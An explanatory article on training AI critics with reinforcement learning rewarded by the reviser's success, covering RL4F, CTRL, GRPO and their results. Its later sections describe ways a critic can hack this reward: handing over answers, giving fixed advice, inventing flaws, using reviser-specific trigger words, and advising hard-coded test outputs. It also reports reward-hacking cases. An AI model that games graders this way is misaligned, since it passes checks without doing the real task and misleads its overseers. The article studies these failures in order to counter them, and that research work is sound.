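# Training AI critics on whether their feedback works, and how critics can exploit the model that revises

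## What does it mean to train a critic on whether its feedback works?

One way to correct a language model's mistakes is to have a second model, the critic, write feedback on its answer. A reviser model then uses the feedback to rewrite the answer. Since 2023, several research groups have trained critics by grading the rewritten answer rather than the feedback, and rewarding or penalizing the critic based on that grade. The method also interests people who work on AI safety, because a critic that reliably finds mistakes could help humans check work that they cannot easily judge alone.

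### The loop

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, included a toy task that shows the whole loop: put a list of words in alphabetical order. The words are mug, greek, book and house. The first answer is "book, greek, house". The critique is "The word mug is missing." A reviser that acts on the critique returns "book, greek, house, mug", and a grader, meaning whatever computes the score, compares this revision with the correct list. The grader here counts the edits (inserting, deleting or replacing a word) that would turn an answer into the correct list:

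score = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer list)

The first answer needs one insertion to become a list of four, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The revision scores 1, and the critic receives that score as its reward. This is called end-task reward because it measures success at the original task rather than the quality of the critique.

A developer can train any model in this loop by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, or freeze it by leaving them unchanged. Usually the same model writes the first answer and later revises it, and usually the developer freezes that model and trains only the critic. Akyürek and colleagues did this because their reviser was GPT-3, which was more than 200 times the size of their critic and which people outside OpenAI could query but hardly retrain. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language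 Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the reviser as a black box, so that their critic can work with strong models whose parameters they never see. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, first teach a reviser to follow critiques faithfully and then freeze it. Freezing also helps researchers interpret the results, because if the reviser never changes, a lasting rise in the scores during training has to come from the critiques.

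*ReCrit* (2026) trains the model that receives the criticism rather than the critic. That model gets supportive, neutral and opposing criticism of its answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) train a single model to write proofs and to look for faults in them.

### Training by example and training by reward

In supervised training, a critic learns by imitation. Someone pairs flawed answers with good critiques, and training adjusts the critic's parameters to make such critiques more probable. The critic can then comment on new answers, but its comments are modeled on those of whoever wrote the examples.

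Reinforcement learning does not use the examples. The model tries something and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the idea with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment it can turn the heater on or off, and it earns 1 point if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that chooses on or off based on the temperature. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings widely. After many trials, the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

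For a critic, the situation is a problem with a first answer, the action is a whole critique, and the policy is the critic model itself. The reward is less direct than the thermostat's, because a critique can affect the score only through what the reviser does with it. The reward is also a single number for the entire critique, so it doesn't show which sentences contributed to it.

Developers usually subtract a second term, the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler), so that the training looks for the critic with the highest value of

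average score of the revision − β × KL(trained critic, starting critic)

KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before reinforcement learning. To calculate it, multiply each possible output's new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old, then add up the results. Suppose a critic used to judge a certain answer correct half the time and now does so nine times in ten. Then KL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If nothing had changed, it would be 0. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Lambert writes that without a restraint like this, training can lead to repeated text, switches of language or nonsense. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether a critique is true. A fluent critique that invents a fault can be just as probable under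 the reference model as one that finds the real fault.

The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what developers actually want. For instance, they want working code, but they measure whether the code passes unit tests, which are short automatic checks on chosen inputs. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells an early case in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. Reward hacking doesn't require intention, because a learning program can find a high-scoring routine more or less by accident, and training then strengthens it.

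Recent cases involve more skill. Rogero reports that in June 2026 the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a set of programming tasks. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Reinforcement learning may encourage such behavior. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and a variant with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The survey treats the comparison as only suggestive because it covers one model family and the rates depend on the tasks.

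### Verdict, account and advice

People want a critique to do at least three things. It should judge the answer correctly, so that the reviser leaves good answers alone and reworks bad ones. It should describe the fault accurately. And it should give advice the reviser can use. Xi and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both divide the critic's job into judging the answer and helping to improve it, so neither separately measures whether the description of the fault is accurate. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers a workable test of this, in which a critique is valid if it comes with evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a checker upholds.

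Xie and colleagues give an example of a critique with all three qualities. The task was to write a function that checks whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The critic judged the code incorrect, explained that the code also required even numbers at even positions, and advised checking the odd positions directly.

However, a critique can have some of these qualities without others. The table compares the critique from the word-sorting task with three invented ones and shows the score each would produce if the reviser did only what it recommends.

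| Critique of "book, greek, house" | Verdict | Account of the fault | Advice | Score of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word mug is missing." | right | true | usable | 1 |
| "Wrong: greek belongs before book." | right | false | harmful | 0.25 |
| "Four words went in and three came out. The list is correct." | wrong | true | none | 0.75 |
| "The list is correct. Still, copy out the four input words and sort them afresh." | wrong | none | usable | 1 |

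The critique that names the missing word gets the same reward as the one that suggests sorting again from scratch, but a human reader could learn what went wrong only from the first.

Real models produce these mismatches too. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to judge 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already marked. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. When its explanation also had to match the experts' account of what was wrong and where, the figure fell to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. The average drop across the models was 12.3 points. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers who read a weak judge model's reasoning classed between 30% and 75% of its correct rejections as lucky, because the judge had not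 done the work to justify them. A true observation can also accompany a wrong verdict. In *AdvancedMathBench*, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and 94 of those rejections were over-strict, often because the model treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error.

Rewarding only the verdict leaves this gap open. Shao and colleagues trained a proof checker whose reward depended on how close its score for a proof came to an expert's, but noted that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They then trained another model to rate whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made this rating part of the reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. This suggests that explanations can improve without the verdicts becoming more accurate,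 though the ratings came from the same model used in the reward, so they are weaker evidence than new expert ratings would be.

Advice can work even when the explanation is partly wrong. In another problem from Xie and colleagues, a program had to count the stretches of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most k 0s or at most k 1s. The code added the number of stretches with at most k 0s to the number with at most k 1s, so it counted a stretch that met both conditions twice. For the string "10" and k = 1, it returned 6 instead of 3. The critic correctly judged the code wrong. Its explanation mentioned overlap, but also falsely claimed that the code looked only at unbroken runs of 0s and of 1s. The critic advised testing every possible stretch, and a reviser that does this gets the right count whatever the original error was.

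### Why developers grade the revision

Rewarding a critic directly for a correct verdict, a true account and usable advice takes a lot of human work, because a person has to read each answer, find the fault and write it up. Akyürek and colleagues note that nobody can do this fast enough for a model that produces a rapid stream of outputs. One of their datasets, on planning everyday tasks, had only 253 training examples with critiques. Harder material requires people with rarer skills. Kong and colleagues relied on experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics and obtained roughly 2,000 annotated proofs to train their own checker. A stronger model can write the critiques instead, but Xi and colleagues consider that expensive and hard to scale as well, and add that the resulting examples often differ a good deal from what the critic being trained would produce.

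The critic can instead write its own critiques and be scored on them, but the difficulty then is how to score them. Comparing them with a reference critique is a poor test, because an answer may have several faults and two good critiques of it may share few words. Akyürek and colleagues judged critiques by the final answer because different critiques can lead to the same correct result. Xie and colleagues say that the helpfulness of a critique is hard to measure directly, and propose using the success of the revision as a proxy.

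Tasks with checkable answers are plentiful. Xie and colleagues started from 26,443 programming problems with test cases and kept 18,820 after cleaning. A computer can run revised programs against those tests as often as training requires, without anyone reading the critiques. End-task reward also adapts the critic to the model that revises. A generally sound comment may do little for a particular reviser, and reinforcement learning favors comments that lead to successful revisions.

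Later designs often also reward the critic's verdict, which an answer key can check just as easily. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards both correct judgments and successful revisions. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in images with text, rewards both the verdict and feedback that brings a verifiable improvement. Neither design separately rewards describing the real fault. *RefCritic* nevertheless found that its critic could identify the wrong step in a mathematical solution without any step-by-step training signal, so a critic can learn to identify real faults as a by-product of these other rewards.

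End-task reward does not guarantee that a critic will give a true and useful account of what is wrong. The critic can also earn reward by exploiting the reviser, which means writing feedback that raises the score some other way.

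## How is such a critic trained, and how much does it help?

The average score that training tries to raise, before the KL penalty, has a simple formula. Let x be the problem, y′ the first answer, c a critique and y the revision. The critic Q writes critique c with probability Q(c | x, y′), and the reviser π then produces revision y with probability π(y | x, y′, c). The grader returns R(y), which for Xie and colleagues is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. The quantity to maximize is

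J = average over problems and first answers of Σ_c Q(c | x, y′) × [Σ_y π(y | x, y′, c) × R(y)]

The part in square brackets is the reviser's chance of success after it reads a particular critique. With a frozen reviser this chance is fixed, so training can raise J only by changing how often the critic writes each critique. Suppose the critic has two possible critiques of an answer and writes each half the time. If the reviser succeeds 60% of the time after the first and 20% after the second, J for this answer is 0.4. If the critic learns to write the first critique 90% of the time, J rises to 0.56.

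Training updates the critic's parameters using an estimate of the gradient of J, which is the average of R(y) × ∇ log Q(c | x, y′). The second factor is the direction that makes critique c more probable, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction. The reviser can be a black box because the formula doesn't include its internals.

### One training step

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL, for Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning. Their critic and reviser both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters. One step of the reinforcement learning goes like this:

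1. The reviser writes a first program for a training problem. It does this four times per problem, so that the critic meets a variety of mistakes.
2. The critic writes eight different critiques of one program, each with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict of correct or incorrect.
3. The reviser receives each critique as if a user had sent it, and rewrites the program. This gives eight revisions.
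4. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, tests each revision and returns 1 or 0.
5. Training makes the critiques that scored above the average of the eight more probable, and the others less probable.

The critic goes through the 18,820 problems twice, which works out at about 1.2 million critiques, each with its own revision and test run.

### Noise, and comparison within a group

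A critique's score depends on chance in two ways, because the critic samples the critique and the reviser samples the revision. If the reviser succeeds 60% of the time after one critique and 40% after another, then with a single revision each, the better critique scores higher in 36% of trials, the two tie in 48%, and the worse one scores higher in 16%. Xie and colleagues write that the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to the number of possible solutions times the number of possible critiques. This is best read as a rule of thumb, because the variance depends on how much the sampled texts differ in outcome, but it explains why they expected trouble.

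Averaging the results of several revisions per critique would reduce the noise. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, but they used one revision per critique in their experiments to save compute. Adding the result of that single revision to the reward still improved both the critic's critiques and its own solutions, compared with rewarding only its verdict, which a guess gets right half the time.

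Another problem with the all-or-nothing score is that the critic learns nothing from a hard problem if every revision fails. One possible remedy is to give partial credit for the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models that write code rather than critiques. The models received a signal more often but did not reliably end up better, because the updates did not consistently favor programs that pass every test.

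Xie and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO trains an additional network, the value network, to predict from a partly written text how much reward it will earn. Training then gives credit according to how far the actual reward exceeds the prediction. The predictions were unstable for critiques. Xie and colleagues suggest that a critique works through its accuracy, completeness and constructiveness together, so it is hard for the network to learn which part earned the reward.

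They replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network. It compares each critique with the others written for the same first answer:

advantage of a critique = (its score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight revisions pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If only one revision passes, its critique gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group affects the critic only through the KL penalty. Training therefore concentrates on answers where the choice of critique seems to matter.

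The comparison also cancels out whatever the eight critiques have in common, such as the problem's difficulty and the first answer's score. Some designs reward the improvement from the first answer to the revision instead of the revision's own score. Within a GRPO group this makes no difference, because it subtracts the same number from all eight scores. But GRPO gives every word in a critique the same advantage, so when a critique with one true sentence and one false one leads to a successful revision, training makes both sentences more probable.

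Two earlier projects trained critics with PPO. Xi and colleagues re-ran one of those methods and compared it with CTRL, which uses GRPO, on three sets of mathematics problems with two sizes of model. CTRL's critic did better in all six comparisons, but never by more than 2.4 percentage points.

### Early critics for GPT-3

In RL4F, the first of those projects, Akyürek and colleagues used T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, as the critic and a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as the reviser. They trained the critic on example critiques, then with PPO. For alphabetization, the reward was the edit-distance score from the word-sorting example. For everyday plans and summaries, it was ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a text shares with a reference text.

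When GPT-3 revised plans, its ROUGE score for single words was 15.8 without a specific critique, 22.1 with the trained critic's feedback and 40.7 with critiques written by people. For summaries, the scores were 54.3, 55.1 and 58.3. The trained critic closed about a quarter of the gap to human critiques on plans and a fifth on summaries. These scores measure the same kind of word overlap that the critic had trained on.

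The alphabetization results are easier to interpret, since a list is either in order or not. The test set had 1,000 lists.

| Feedback to GPT-3 | Lists in exactly the right order |
|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 63.7% |
| Critic with supervised training only | 38.9% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 66.1% |
| The fixed message "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Correct critiques | 75.9% |

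The supervised critic was trained on lists that a program had scrambled in set ways. GPT-3 makes different mistakes, so the critiques often misled it and made its results much worse. Reinforcement learning recovered 27 points, which is good evidence that end-task reward can adapt a critic to its reviser. But the finished critic beat a fixed message with no information about the list by only 0.2 points, or about two lists. The rise from 63.7% to 66.1% therefore does not show that the critiques told GPT-3 anything more than to look again. Correct critiques brought GPT-3 to 75.9%, so a better critic could have helped more.

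The trained critic did have a small advantage when feedback continued for several rounds. It led to up to seven further corrections, while GPT-3 gained nothing from receiving the fixed message again and sometimes scrambled a list that was already in order. Akyürek and colleagues also looked for language drift and saw little, though they did not measure it.

In much newer work, part of the gain also comes from the reviser's ability to improve on a second try. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic with GRPO for writing tasks, where a judge model compared the revision with the first draft. On a writing benchmark, first drafts averaged 72.33, revisions made without a critique averaged 73.30, and revisions made with this critic averaged 74.44, so almost half of the improvement did not need a critic.

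*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searches or clicks. After a failed attempt, a model with 7 billion parameters writes a short reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The agent, a frozen GPT-3 or GPT-4, reads this before it tries again. The smaller model's reward is the new attempt's score minus the old one's. Yao and colleagues trained this model with PPO, adjusting at most 2.25 million parameters that they had added to it.

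On HotPotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, GPT-3 succeeded on 34% of 100 test questions without feedback. After four retries, it reached 50% with reflections from an untrained model and 54% with reflections from the trained one. On AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, training raised the success rate after four retries from 84% to 100%. Retrying with untrained reflections had already produced much of the gain on both tasks. On WebShop, an online shopping task, training raised the success rate only from 35% to 36%. Yao and colleagues suspect that verbal feedback is a poor fit for shopping, which needs wide exploration and precise search terms.

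### What each stage of CTRL added

CTRL also begins with supervised training, but without human critiques. Xie and colleagues ran each first program in the sandbox and turned the result into a hint. If the program passed every test, they noted in the hint that it was correct and recommended brief praise. If it failed every test, they recommended a fresh start. If it passed only some, they included an input on which it had failed, with the expected and actual outputs. If it crashed, they included the error and the code that caused it.

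Xie and colleagues showed the untrained model these hints, told it to write critiques without mentioning them, and discarded any critique that mentioned them anyway. They then trained the critic to write the remaining critiques without seeing the hints, which teaches it to infer from the code alone what running it in the sandbox would have shown. After that, they trained the critic with reinforcement learning, following the steps described above.

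The next table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, after one round of revision, always by Qwen2.5-Coder. The correction and regression rates are shares of all answers, so the pass rate with the finished critic is 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76.

| Critic | Pass rate | Correction rate | Regression rate | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 61.19 |
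| After supervised training | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 68.55 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 69.10 |

After supervised training, the pass rate was the same as with the untrained critic. The trained critic helped the reviser fix more wrong programs but also led it to break more correct ones. Only 7.88% of the first programs were correct, and the regression rate was 3.03% of all programs, so the reviser broke nearly two in five of the correct ones. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about one in nine and raised the share of wrong programs that were fixed from about 3.8% to 5.1%. It added 3.4 points to the pass rate, about two thirds from breaking fewer correct programs and one third from fixing more wrong ones.

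By contrast, more than nine tenths of the improvement in the critic's verdicts came during supervised training, before it received any end-task reward. The verdicts are measured by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of programs the critic puts in a class that belong there with the share of programs in that class that it finds. The table averages F1 over passing and failing programs. This average rose by 7.4 points in supervised training and by only 0.6 in reinforcement learning. That makes sense, because the sandbox hints told the critic during supervised training which programs were correct. During reinforcement learning, the lower of the two class scores rose from 41.26 to 45.02, while the higher one fell from 95.54 to 93.19.

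The critic can also comment on the reviser's new program, and the loop stops when the critic judges a program correct. The pass rate on CodeContests was 14.18% after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five, which is about double the starting rate. After five rounds, the correction rate was 9.21% of all answers and the regression rate was still 0.85%. The pass rate after five rounds was only 9.21% with the untrained critic and 12.48% with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the critic. If every round had fixed and broken the same proportions of programs as the first, the pass rate would have reached 15.0% after two rounds and 17.8% after three. The gains shrink presumably because the programs still wrong after a round are the harder ones.

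When Xie and colleagues let the untrained model see the test results before it wrote its critique, the reviser also reached 11.76% in one round. The trained critic did as well without running any code. The improvement was smaller on easier problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, one round with the trained critic raised the pass rate from 30.54% to 33.21%, while the untrained critic raised it to 32.14%. On MBPP+, which tests basic programming, the trained critic raised it from 77.83% to 78.84%.

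Supervised training's share of the benefit depends on the task. In the mathematics experiments by Xi and colleagues, a supervised critic raised a small model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 36.90% to 44.24%, and CTRL's reinforcement learning then raised it to 46.14%. On AQuA, a multiple-choice set, the supervised critic lowered accuracy from 50.00% to 46.46%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 53.54%.

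Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, train a critic for agents without the supervised stage. They stop a frozen agent at a random step, have the critic write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue to the end from each one. The reward is whether the agent succeeds. They train the critic with a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every score is the same and draws new ones. The critic and the agent are both versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages, the agent answered 21.56% correctly alone, 23.25% with the critic before training and 46.88% with the critic after training.

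Here nearly all the benefit came from end-task reward. When Polezhaev and colleagues instead trained the agent itself with reinforcement learning until it stopped improving, it reached 49.69%. A new critic trained for that stronger agent raised this to 63.56%. Training a critic therefore helped almost as much as training the agent, and the gains were partly additive. They caution that on short, single-step tasks, the best critic might solve the problem itself and tell the agent to copy the solution.

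### Slower programs

The critic trained by CTRL tends to recommend rewriting a program rather than patching it. On CodeContests, the average similarity between the first and revised programs (where 1 means identical code) was 0.482 when the untrained model criticized its own work and 0.313 with the trained critic. The revised programs were also slower. On LiveCodeBench, 10.54% of first programs timed out, compared with 8.93% of those revised after a critique from GPT-4o and 16.61% of those revised after one from the trained critic.

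Xie and colleagues attribute the rise in timeouts to the revised programs being more comprehensive. The critic's advice on counting stretches of 0s and 1s suggests another explanation, that the critic recommends slow methods. It advised checking every possible stretch, which is simple and reliable but slow on long inputs. The training reward depended only on passing the tests, so a slow program that finished within the time limit received the same reward as a fast one. The pass rate on this benchmark still rose by 2.67 points, even though timeouts rose by 6.07.

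### Other revisers

A critic that helps only the model it was trained with would be of limited use, so Xie and colleagues tested theirs with GPT-4o writing and revising the programs. They did not train the critic any further. Pass rates after one round were mixed.

| Critic for GPT-4o | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
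| GPT-4o itself | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| Trained with CTRL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the trained critic was clearly the best, and GPT-4o reached 25.45% after five rounds. What the critic learned in training therefore carried over to helping a stronger model. Training apparently made the critic less useful on LiveCodeBench, where it still improved on having no critic, but by less than the same model had before training. It was still behind after five rounds, with 34.11% against 35.54% for the untrained critic. On MBPP+, none of the critics made much difference.

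Kim and colleagues also found that critics partly transfer to other revisers. They trained three critics, each for a different reviser, with a reward that also depended on whether the reviser followed the critique. They used each critic's feedback to produce better drafts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on those drafts. The model's writing score rose by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, by 2.75 with one trained for a smaller Qwen3 model, and by 2.29 with one trained for a small Llama model.

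The advice critic for agents transferred well to an unfamiliar agent when the relevant passages came with the question. It raised the MuSiQue score of Kimi K3, a far larger model, from 38.56% to 51.00%. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead, a critic trained for that setting raised Kimi K3's score from 20.06% to 26.25%, but raised that of Qwen3.8-27B, another unfamiliar agent, only from 26.69% to 27.50%. Polezhaev and colleagues also tested Qwen3.8-27B on a harder set of web-search questions, where its success rate fell from 48.83% to 44.53% when it was given the critic trained on supplied passages.

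## Why can a critic earn reward without finding the mistake?

A critique affects the reward only through the revisions that follow it. Its whole contribution to the formula for J is the part in square brackets, which is the reviser's chance of success after reading critique c, or V(c) for short. Two critiques that make the same revisions equally likely earn the same reward on average, even if one is true and the other is invented. A true diagnosis earns more than a false one only if it helps this particular reviser more.

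Kim and colleagues point out that a generic or irrelevant critique can earn a high reward because the revision improved for other reasons, and a well-targeted critique can earn a low one because the reviser failed to follow it. *ReCrit* makes a similar point about the model receiving the critique. If only the final answer counts, that model scores 0 whether it could never solve the problem or abandoned a correct answer under criticism.

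J is the average of V over the critiques that the critic writes, so no critic can beat one that always writes the critique with the highest V. The best critic under this objective is therefore the best prompt-writer for one frozen reviser. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) addressed almost the same problem without critiques. It used reinforcement learning to train a small network to write prompts of two or five tokens (words or pieces of words) for a frozen language model, and rewarded the network when the model did well at the task. The learned prompts beat hand-written ones on every dataset in the main classification tests, but they were often ungrammatical gibberish. Akyürek and colleagues note that RLPrompt resembles their own method, in which the critic also reads the first answer. Most critics have a better starting point because they begin as fluent models, but the objective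 itself does not favor meaningful text.

### A worked example

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and the first answer is their sum, 53. But this counts the six multiples of both twice, so the right answer is 47. The critic writes four critiques, and a rather weak reviser responds to each. The success rates in this example are invented.

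| Critique of "53" | Type | Success rate | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You counted the multiples of 15 twice." | accurate diagnosis | 45% | −0.42 |
| "The answer is 47." | answer stated | 97% | +1.66 |
| "Check your work again." | no diagnosis | 30% | −1.02 |
| "You miscounted the multiples of 3. Start over and list every number." | false diagnosis, full rewrite | 50% | −0.22 |

The average success rate is 55.5% and the standard deviation is about 25.1 points, so the accurate diagnosis gets (45 − 55.5) ÷ 25.1 = −0.42. Training therefore makes the accurate diagnosis less probable, even though that diagnosis helps the reviser more than a bare request to check again. Training also makes the false diagnosis less probable, but by a smaller amount.

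This calculation uses the success rates as scores. If each critique instead gets one pass-or-fail revision, and the four critiques are equally common in a large group, the average advantages have the same signs and order but are about half as large (−0.21, +0.84, −0.51 and −0.11).

Whether training favors the accurate diagnosis depends on what else the critic writes. Without the critique that states the answer, the average falls to 41.7%, and the advantages become +0.39 for the accurate diagnosis, −1.37 for "check your work again" and +0.98 for the false diagnosis. The accurate diagnosis therefore becomes more common at first. But as the critic stops writing "check your work again", the average rises toward 50%, and once it passes 45%, the accurate diagnosis starts to become less common too. With enough training and no KL penalty, the critic ends up writing the critique with the highest success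 rate, even if its lead is only five points.

### Ways to exploit the reviser

A critic can earn reward by giving the same advice for every answer. If nine in ten first answers are right, "This is correct, keep it" leads to success about 90% of the time. If nearly all are wrong, "Start again from scratch" is a safe default. GRPO weakens this incentive, but only for a critic that can tell right answers from wrong ones. Such a critic earns more by varying its advice, because GRPO compares critiques of the same answer. Xi and colleagues saw both overcautious and overaggressive critics under rewards based on the revision (see "Why do some critics learn to say 'leave it' and others 'change it'?").

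"The answer is 47" is an example of answer handover. Some models do this without being rewarded for it. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, when told to stop its critique at the first wrong step, frequently continued until it had produced the correct answer. End-task reward could strengthen this existing behavior (see "Do critics learn to hand over the answer?").

A critic can also get credit when the reviser succeeds just by trying again. In the example, "Check your work again" leads to success 30% of the time, but the reviser might have done as well without a critique. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) attributes a large share of the gains over several rounds to repeated attempts. *ProCrit* discourages generic comments by treating feedback as neutral if no observable improvement follows, but a lucky second try also counts as an observable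 improvement. Every critique in a GRPO group is followed by a second try, so this credit mostly cancels out. It probably inflates the reported gains more than it distorts the critic's training (see "Does a better revision show that the critique helped?").

Some wording may work on only one reviser. Suppose an accident of training makes a reviser recalculate everything whenever a critique contains the words "boundary case". A critic could then earn more reward by adding those words to every critique, even when the answer has no boundary case, but they wouldn't help a different reviser. Strange wording isn't always so specific, though. The gibberish prompts that Deng and colleagues found for one model also worked well on others (see "Do critiques turn into messages that work on only one reviser?").

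Finally, a critic can give advice that games the grader. If the unit tests for a program try only a few short strings, the critic could suggest storing the expected results for those strings. The revision would pass the tests but still be wrong. Better tests would prevent this, but they wouldn't prevent answer handover, because it produces correct revisions.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, studied a case similar to this last one. They had a strong model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for a frozen model to raise a deliberately flawed reward. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favored following the hint. Across their tasks, instructions that led to frequent exploitation often described the exploit in plain words, and removing those passages reduced the exploitation.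 A person reading the instructions could therefore often spot the exploit, but the same may not be true of a critic's feedback. The strong model wrote the instructions without any reinforcement learning on the flawed reward, and in most runs its own prompt told it to look for exploits (see "If the grader can be gamed, will the critic help game it?").

### Comparison with over-optimized reward models

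A similar problem arises with learned reward models, which predict which of two texts a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against one of the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

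score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value of 0 about 2.7 times as far out.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the effect of data. In its analysis, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about log M, further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the achievable gain slowly, since the square root of log M grows by only about 40% from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in the paper's experiments.

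The reviser and the grader together act as the critic's reward model, because they turn a critique into a score. Developers want that score to reflect whether the critique is true and useful. If it doesn't, a decline in the critiques' quality is harder to notice than the decline in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Even with sound unit tests, the diagnoses can get worse while the programs improve and the pass rate rises, so only a separate check of the critiques would reveal the decline. This decline is also harder to fix by adding data. More comparisons give a reward model more information about what people prefer, but more programming problems with tests add no direct information about whether a diagnosis is true.

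*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a condition for when such a decline begins. If p is the share of outputs that the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted outputs that are hacks, the share of good outputs is p × (1 − q). This share falls when the growth in q outweighs the growth in p. For instance, if p rises from 67% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 50%, good outputs fall from 47% to 40%. The same arithmetic applies to critics if q is the share of successful revisions that did not depend on a correct diagnosis. In the paper's simulations, runs with the same starting p and q could develop differently, so measuring both before training would not be enough to predict the outcome.

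A judge model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples also does not reliably predict how well it will train another model. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judge models to pick the better of two stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing model trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from a larger reference model. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the result. For critics, this suggests that even if correct diagnoses are linked to successful revisions before training, they may not be afterward.

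Grading the critique's text also causes problems. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for covering the points in human critiques learned to write too many points. When the measure also penalized surplus points, long training led the model to repeat identical critiques.

### When a true diagnosis pays best

Critics may still give true diagnoses, since telling a capable reviser what is wrong may often be the easiest way to get a good revision. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for models that reason before they answer. If correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, and the groups of sampled responses are large, GRPO makes correct reasoning more probable even though only the answer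 earns reward. In their tests, the trained model solved more problems with reasoning that a checker model judged correct.

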